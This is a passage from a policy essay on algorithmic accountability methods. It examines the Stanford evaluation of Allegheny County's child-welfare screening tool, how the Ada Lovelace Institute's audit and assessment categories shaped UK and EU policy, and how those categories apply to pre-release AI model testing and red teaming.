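The county hired Stanford University researchers to evaluate the tool. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compares about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. It leaves out the first four months of the tool's use, when the county's rules prevented the tool from scoring many families.

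The workload figures show why the counterfactual matters. Before the tool's launch, the share of children whom staff sent for investigation had been falling by about 0.45 percentage points a month, and afterwards it stopped falling. The share was 48.2% before the launch and 46.2% after it, so a simple comparison suggests that the tool slightly reduced investigations. If the decline would have continued without the tool, the tool led to more investigations, but nobody knows whether it would have.

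### What the Stanford evaluation found

The evaluators counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action, such as opening a case, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. After they adjusted for differences between the two groups of children, the share of decisions to investigate that were accurate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The gain of 2.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 4.8) amounts to roughly 24 more children a month. Accuracy jumped by about 10 points at the launch and then declined by about half a point a month.

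A decision *not* to investigate counted as accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days. The share of these decisions that were accurate fell from 84.7% to 83.5%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The evaluators also expected the tool to make staff more consistent, but found no significant change in consistency among the 11 screeners with enough cases to compare.

These are the combined effects of the tool and everything else that changed with it. For instance, the county stopped requiring a home visit for every reported family with a child aged 4 to 6, and gave screeners a bigger role in recommending decisions. The evaluators could adjust for families' characteristics but couldn't separate the tool's effects from those of these policies.

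The measure of accuracy has problems too, because opening a case shows that an investigator thought a family needed attention but doesn't show that the county protected a child. A repeat report is even weaker evidence. The first version of the tool predicted both repeat reports and removals from home. The county later stopped predicting repeat reports because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect, as its human services department explained in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). The Stanford evaluators had used repeat reports in both of their accuracy measures.

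The findings on race are the hardest to interpret. The table gives the share of investigated children whose investigation counted as accurate.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White children, unadjusted | 39.3% | 46.4% |
| Black children, unadjusted | 47.3% | 47.5% |
| White children, adjusted | 43.0% | 49.5% |
| Black children, adjusted | 45.5% | 45.4% |

Almost all of the improvement was for white children. The gap shrank from 8 points to about 1 in the unadjusted figures. In the adjusted figures, which compare children in similar households with similar risk scores, a small gap became a 4-point gap in the opposite direction. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince concluded that there were "no large or consistent differences" by race or age, and the Ada Lovelace Institute quoted that conclusion in 2020. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services went further in its *Impact Evaluation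 Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), listing reduced racial disparities in case openings as a key finding. That finding fits the unadjusted figures much better than the adjusted ones.

The evaluators warned that nobody knows the true rate of mistreatment in each group. If staff had been overlooking white children in danger, investigating more cases involving white children corrected that mistake. But if staff were already investigating Black families too often, the tool did little to make those investigations more justified.

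### Why later studies differ

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied more than 100,000 reports to the same hotline from 2010 to 2020. They used difference-in-differences to measure how the gap between Black and white families changed after the tool's launch. Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child, and the tool reduced that gap by 2 points. Among reports with the same risk score, it reduced a 5.9-point gap by 2.7 points. The biggest change was at the highest scores, where staff began to investigate more reports about white children. The gap in case openings after an investigation fell by more than 5 points and nearly closed.

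Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they helped build the tool, so a reader may want to check their results against someone else's. The Stanford figures are a fair check, and the two studies roughly agree on the size of the change. In the unadjusted Stanford data, the racial gap in decisions to investigate also shrank by about 2 points, and the gap in what followed an investigation moved by 6 or 7 points in white children's direction. The studies differ on the size of the initial gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues found an initial gap of about 6 points in case openings, so the change nearly closed it. The adjusted Stanford gap was initially only 2.5 points, so a change of similar size reversed it.

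The choice of comparison group matters as much as the choice of outcome. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) studied a later version of the tool, using reports from October 2019 to March 2021. When staff chose to investigate a report, the risk that the county would remove the child from home within 180 days was 2.7 percentage points lower than before the tool existed. The same risk fell by 1.5 points after abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score. The difference of 1.2 points might be due to the tool, but this estimate is uncertain because the period included the Covid-19 pandemic and further policy changes. The share of investigated children whom the county accepted for services fell by 8 points, although the first evaluation had treated further action as a sign of accuracy.

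In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical fault, teams could see a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. This allowed a better comparison than an earlier year would have, because the same agency was working under the same policies on the same days. Across about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports. It had no such effect on higher-risk reports, and its influence faded over time. In Allegheny, by contrast, the main effect had been on high-risk reports, for which the county had made investigation the default.

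A randomised trial, which assigns access to the score at random, gives the most reliable counterfactual. Allegheny County decided against one, mainly for practical reasons. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, Grimon and Mills ran one elsewhere and found that access to a score reduced hospital-reported injuries to children and racial disparities in intervention.

All these researchers studied people using a tool, and people often disagree with it. In the first two years, Allegheny's staff followed the default to investigate in only 61% of the cases where it applied. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined a period when a glitch made the tool show some wrong scores, and found that screeners were less likely to follow the wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's decisions with what the tool would have decided alone, and their results suggest that staff softened its effects. Rittenhouse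 and colleagues object that the county never meant the tool to work alone. Whether staff improved on the tool is also a separate question from whether the tool improved on the old process. Staff could make the tool's results fairer even if those results were already fairer than the old process.

### Can an evaluation make a practice look legitimate?

The Ada Lovelace Institute reported concerns that the Stanford evaluation had lent legitimacy to predictive scoring and encouraged its spread in children's services. Allegheny County had commissioned the evaluation, and its press release, *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019), listed improved accuracy among the key findings. An official elsewhere who read only the press release could easily take a 2.9-point gain on a disputed measure as proof that such tools work.

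In the county's defence, it awarded the contract through an open competition, had two peer reviewers comment on drafts, and published the full tables. It also paid a separate firm to study how staff used the tool, according to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. Because the tables are public, anyone can see that the county's summary on race is more favourable than the adjusted results.

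This openness helps readers check the findings, but the county still chose what to evaluate. Its evaluators tested whether staff selected cases that later led to action. They didn't examine whether a government should score parents using their jail and court records, or whether the money would have done more good if spent on direct help for families. Some critics regard the tools as surveillance of poor families, and greater accuracy doesn't address that objection. An evaluator who looked only at race could miss this problem. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a study of 121 American counties in which scoring tools, used at a later stage of the process, narrowed racial gaps but may have increased intervention in low-income families.

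Agencies sometimes abandon these tools even when they have no legal duty to. Oregon's Department of Human Services stopped using an algorithm after people raised concerns about its effect on Black families, and California's Department of Social Services dropped its plans for one, partly over worries about racial equity.

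## How far did the report shape later audit and evaluation policy?

After April 2020, British and European officials wrote a good deal of policy on assessing algorithms, and much of it resembles parts of "Examining the Black Box". Resemblance alone doesn't show influence, because officials could have read the same older research as the Ada Lovelace Institute. A citation is better evidence because it shows that officials knew the report, but they might have reached the same policy without it.

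### Who cited the report?

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law in the UK, made the fullest documented use of the report. Its 2021 paper *Algorithms* examines how companies' algorithms can harm customers and rivals, for example by charging some people more without their knowledge. The paper cites the report three times, and together the citations cover all four methods.

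The CMA divided its methods of investigation by whether investigators have access to a company's data or code. Those without access can carry out what the CMA said the Institute and DataKind UK "call a 'bias audit'". Those with access can carry out a "regulatory inspection", for which the CMA cited the report again. The CMA cited it a third time to support a remark that risk assessments and impact evaluations could help companies design their systems responsibly.

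Later in the paper, the CMA gave examples of remedies it might impose after an investigation. One was to make a company publish algorithmic risk assessments of planned systems, impact evaluations of existing ones, or both. The CMA cited no source for this remedy, but the paper cites the report elsewhere, and the remedy uses the report's terms and its distinction between planned and existing systems. That distinction probably helped the CMA specify what it might demand. The CMA described no case in which it had imposed either requirement.

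The CMA also had examples of regulators examining algorithms from the inside, which the Institute had largely lacked in 2020. When the European Commission investigated Google's shopping comparison service, it analysed 1.7 billion search queries and simulated swapping the order of results to see whether people's clicks changed. In an Australian case against the hotel search site Trivago, experts analysed the site's code as well as its input and output data.

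The CMA thought a randomised trial might be the most effective way to audit many algorithms. Web companies already run such trials on their users routinely. Microsoft has described running more than 200 at once on its search engine, Bing. A regulator could order a new trial or reuse the results of an old one. It would use an inspector's powers to get the data and an evaluator's methods to measure the effect on customers, so the study would belong to two of the report's categories.

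The report's other documented uses are weaker evidence of its influence. In June 2020, 13 organisations, including Amnesty International and the campaign group Avaaz, wrote to the European Commission about online platforms. They wanted a regulator with the power to interview the people who build a platform's algorithms, observe how people use them and find out what data went into them. The Institute had used "inspection" to mean much the same thing, and the signatories ended by calling for "algorithm inspection". But they cited the report in a footnote to a different request, for compulsory human rights impact assessments. The footnote shows that they knew the report, but it doesn't show that they got the idea of inspection from it.

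The Ada Lovelace Institute lists three examples of the report's policy impact: the letter, the CMA paper, and a joint briefing by Demos, Doteveryone, Global Partners Digital, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and Open Rights Group. It says the report influenced the five organisations' thinking and led them to prefer "inspection" to "audit". The briefing is the only example in which the Institute claims to have changed anyone's thinking, but it is also the hardest to check because the Institute describes it as confidential. Global Partners Digital and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue had also signed the letter, so the letter and the briefing aren't fully independent signs of influence.

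### How the UK government changed the categories

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, wanted to encourage a British market in "AI assurance", the government's term for measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets stated criteria. In an April 2021 blog post, *The need for effective AI assurance*, the CDEI made much the same complaint as the Institute had a year earlier, that people were using "audit" for both "bias audits" and compliance audits like an accountant's. It used the same example of equally good CVs under different names.

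Two days later, the CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) divided the methods into two groups. Compliance assurance checks a system against an existing standard, while risk assurance is used to answer open-ended questions about how the system works. The CDEI classed bias audits as risk assurance, along with impact assessments and impact evaluations, although an auditor who sends in matched CVs is asking a very narrow question.

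In December 2021, the CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* replaced the two families with a spectrum. The spectrum runs from impact assessments, for matters that call for judgement, to formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a requirement. The CDEI later became a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which published a similar list in its *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* in June 2023. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) gave a shorter list. The table traces the Institute's four methods through these texts.

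| The Institute's term (2020) | Blog posts, April 2021 | Roadmap, December 2021 | Portfolio, June 2023 | Introduction, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bias audit** | Same term | Same term | Same term | Same term |
| **Regulatory inspection** | No separate entry; nearest is "business and compliance audit" | A type of compliance audit | A type of compliance audit | No separate entry; "compliance audit" remains |
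| **Algorithmic risk assessment** | "Impact assessment" | "Impact assessment"; "risk assessment" now means risks to the business | "Impact assessment" | "Impact assessment"; "risk assessment" covers risks to people and to the business |
| **Algorithmic impact evaluation** | "Impact evaluation", in the second post | "Impact evaluation" | "Impact evaluation" | Not listed |

The new meaning of "risk assessment" could cause confusion. In a risk assessment in the Institute's sense, the council with the housing benefit model would consider whether a wrongly flagged claimant might miss the rent. In the roadmap's sense, it would consider what might disrupt its own work, such as damage to its reputation. The claimant's rent would come under "impact assessment", so a council that did only a "risk assessment" could leave it out. By 2024 the government had widened the term again to include bias, privacy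 and misuse as well as reputation. An undated UK government toolkit for public bodies, *Purpose of the Toolkit*, likewise lists financial losses to the organisation alongside unfairness to particular groups.

Treating inspection as a kind of compliance audit was a smaller change, because the Institute's table had already listed both regulators and compliance professionals as people who inspect. But a compliance audit can also mean a review of whether a company follows its internal policies, which a private firm can do without any legal powers. A minister who asks for "compliance audits" might therefore get something much weaker than an inspection.

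These changes suited the CDEI's purpose. The Institute wrote for policymakers who wanted to hold the operators of algorithms to account, while the CDEI was trying to create an assurance industry. Most of the CDEI's examples are products that a company could buy. Its example of a "bias audit" is a software platform that a company's own data scientists can use to look for bias, which is very different from researchers testing a company that hasn't invited them. The CDEI did warn that companies might choose assurance services mainly to improve their reputations.

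The CDEI's example of an impact evaluation was even weaker. It cited an impact assessment that a Council of Europe committee was still designing, because organisations would repeat the assessment and so evaluate effects later. It cited no study of an algorithm's actual effects on people, although the Allegheny County evaluation had been public since 2019.

The 2024 introduction leaves impact evaluation out of its list of techniques, and none of its six worked examples is an impact evaluation. The government called the list a "sample", and the portfolio page still includes impact evaluation, so officials haven't formally abandoned the method. But the introduction is for organisations new to the subject, and they will learn from it how to forecast a system's effects, but not that they could study those effects afterwards.

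### Did the CDEI get its categories from the report?

The CDEI didn't name the report in the text of either blog post, and the short version of its roadmap doesn't cite it, despite having 25 footnotes. DSIT's portfolio page doesn't credit it either. The 2024 introduction praises the Institute's impact assessment for healthcare but gives no source for its list of techniques. The Institute contributed to the UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), so it was in touch with officials by then, but officials had settled on most of the categories three years earlier.

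There is some circumstantial evidence that the report influenced later policy. In January 2021 the CMA treated "bias audit" as the Institute's own term, and three months later the CDEI used it to make the report's point that "audit" has two meanings. But the CDEI was working with researchers at University College London who had done their own survey of AI auditing, and New York's council put "bias audit" into Local Law 144 the same year. The report is a plausible source for the CDEI's account of audits, but the only evidence is shared vocabulary. The evidence is weaker for the other two methods, because governments had been assessing and evaluating the impact of their policies for decades.

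Later policy may also have influenced the Institute. Its 2023 survey of methods, *AI assurance?*, cited the CDEI's roadmap and listed "compliance audit" as a type of audit, which the 2020 report did not.

### European law

Under the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, very large online platforms must each year assess the risks they pose to society and pay for an independent audit of whether they comply with the act. The European Commission can also inspect the platforms. Approved researchers have a right to request data, which they could use to evaluate a platform's effects.

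Each of these duties loosely matches one of the Institute's methods. The risk assessments cover services that already have millions of users, so they are partly studies of real effects. The yearly audit is broad, like an inspection, but the platform pays the firm that carries it out, so it shares the weakness of New York's bias audits. The resemblance also doesn't show where the law came from. The 13 organisations asked the Commission for similar powers in 2020, but nothing in their letter shows that the Commission acted because of it, let alone because of a report cited in one of its footnotes.

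There is evidence that the EU's AI Act drew on a different source. The act requires public bodies and some companies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using certain high-risk systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) reports that the people discussing this rule were looking to a Dutch government tool, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment. Dutch officials from several professions use it to discuss whether to adopt an algorithm and which rights it might infringe. The tool is a risk assessment in the Institute's sense, but the Institute didn't claim that it was based on the Institute's own work.

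It is too early to judge how well the European version works, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### The Institute revises its own scheme

By 2023 the Institute had revised the four categories. It renamed the bias audit a "technical audit", citing the 2020 report, and defined it as a narrow test of a specific hypothesis about a system. Unequal treatment was now only one example of what the test might look for. The Institute also separated compliance audits, which it expected outside firms to carry out, from inspections by regulators with legal powers. This division fits the Digital Services Act better than the 2020 scheme did, because the act provides for both.

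The Institute also added "sociotechnical" audits, which examine how a system affects the society around it. The Institute conceded that in practice these look more like impact assessments than audits.

The biggest change was to risk assessment and impact evaluation, which "Examining the Black Box" had distinguished mainly by timing in 2020. In 2023 the Institute defined an impact assessment as a study of good and bad effects, and a risk assessment as a similar study of how likely the bad effects are. It wrote that both usually happen early, but either may happen after launch. It did not include "impact evaluation" among its key terms.

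The Institute had good reason to change its definitions, since an AI system can change after launch and it wanted assessors to keep returning to their forecasts. But the new definitions bring back an ambiguity that the 2020 report had tried to remove, because a law that requires an "impact assessment" could again mean a forecast, a study of results or both. In one of the Institute's own examples, Google hired the consultancy BSR to assess the human rights risks of software that recognises celebrities in pictures. BSR made recommendations before the launch, such as including only people who had voluntarily sought public attention. The Institute noted that the assessment dealt with hypothetical uses and didn't go on to study real ones, a gap that the 2020 definitions would have made obvious to a reader.

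Evidence of how assessments worked in practice was still scarce in 2023. The Institute described ten methods of risk or impact assessment that year, but it could find no published example or record of use for three of them, and a fourth was not yet in use. It repeated its 2020 call for case studies showing whether an assessment had changed a system's design.

### Tests of a model before release

The four methods work best when a system has a definite purpose, like scoring benefit claims or sorting job applications. A general-purpose AI model, such as one behind a chatbot, has no single purpose. The UK government's 2024 introduction distinguishes a model, such as GPT-4, from a system built on it, such as ChatGPT. One model can be part of thousands of systems, and before its release it may not be part of any.

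Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help criminals break into computer networks. Testers count how many practice networks the model breaks into. As in a bias audit, they are testing a single hypothesis by comparing inputs with outputs, but the hypothesis isn't about unequal treatment. The test isn't an inspection either, because the testers may not be checking compliance with any rule and aren't looking at how the developer's staff behave. An impact evaluator would have no affected population to study.

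A risk assessment is the closest fit, because the developer does the work before launch to prevent harm. But a risk assessment considers what might happen, and these testers' measurements of what the model can do are only one piece of evidence for that. To estimate the harm, the developer would also have to consider who will have access to the model, what safeguards it will have and how well companies defend their networks.

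The Institute's 2023 definition of a technical audit covers more of this test, because it no longer requires a hypothesis about bias and allows a company to test its own systems. The fit is still imperfect, since the Institute described audits as usually external and usually done after a system is in use.

In 2021, the CMA pointed out another weakness of testing before release when it discussed letting companies try out algorithms under a regulator's supervision. An algorithm may behave differently after some time in use than it did in a test, particularly if it learns or interacts with other companies' algorithms. The CMA was thinking of systems such as pricing software. If several shops' programs learn to keep prices high together, an assessor who examines each program separately may find nothing wrong. None of the four methods was designed to detect harm that arises from interactions between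 systems.

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Testing a model under these powers is part of what the Institute called an inspection. But in 2020 the Institute also wanted inspectors to watch how staff work with a system, and the Commission can't do that for every business that builds on a model.

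### Other ways to sort the methods

Many developers use "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The CDEI listed it under risk assurance in 2021, but in 2023 the Institute made it a separate category from audits and risk assessments. The Institute gave the example of the AI company Anthropic, which recruited online workers to provoke a chatbot into making harmful statements.

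In *Assessing AI*, a survey of methods for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil rights organisation, Bogen (2025) pointed out that even "red teaming" can refer to more than one activity. A developer looking for unforeseen harms needs many different testers who are free to try anything, while one checking whether a particular safeguard works may do better with a few specialists and a fixed procedure. Bogen also found that people were using "audit", "impact assessment" and "evaluation" interchangeably, nearly five years after the Institute had tried to separate them. She wrote that what some people call an evaluation can involve almost the same techniques as an audit, citing, among other works, a 2024 report by the Institute itself.

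Bogen proposed describing any assessment by how broad its question is and how independent the assessor is, rather than defining each term again. The question can range from an open search for harms to a measurement against a fixed threshold. Independence ranges from a company assessing itself to outsiders who choose their own questions and publish what they like. *Gender Shades* would count as specific and highly independent, and Canada's questionnaire as much broader but low in independence. The test on practice networks, which was hard to place among the Institute's four methods, is a specific test with low independence if the developer runs it.

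Bogen's scheme accommodates new kinds of test better because it doesn't depend on a test's purpose or timing. It also makes the assessor's independence explicit, which the CDEI's labels don't. But its two dimensions don't cover timing or legal powers. A legislator who asked for a broad, highly independent assessment would still have to decide whether it should take place before or after launch, and what happens if the company refuses to hand over its data.
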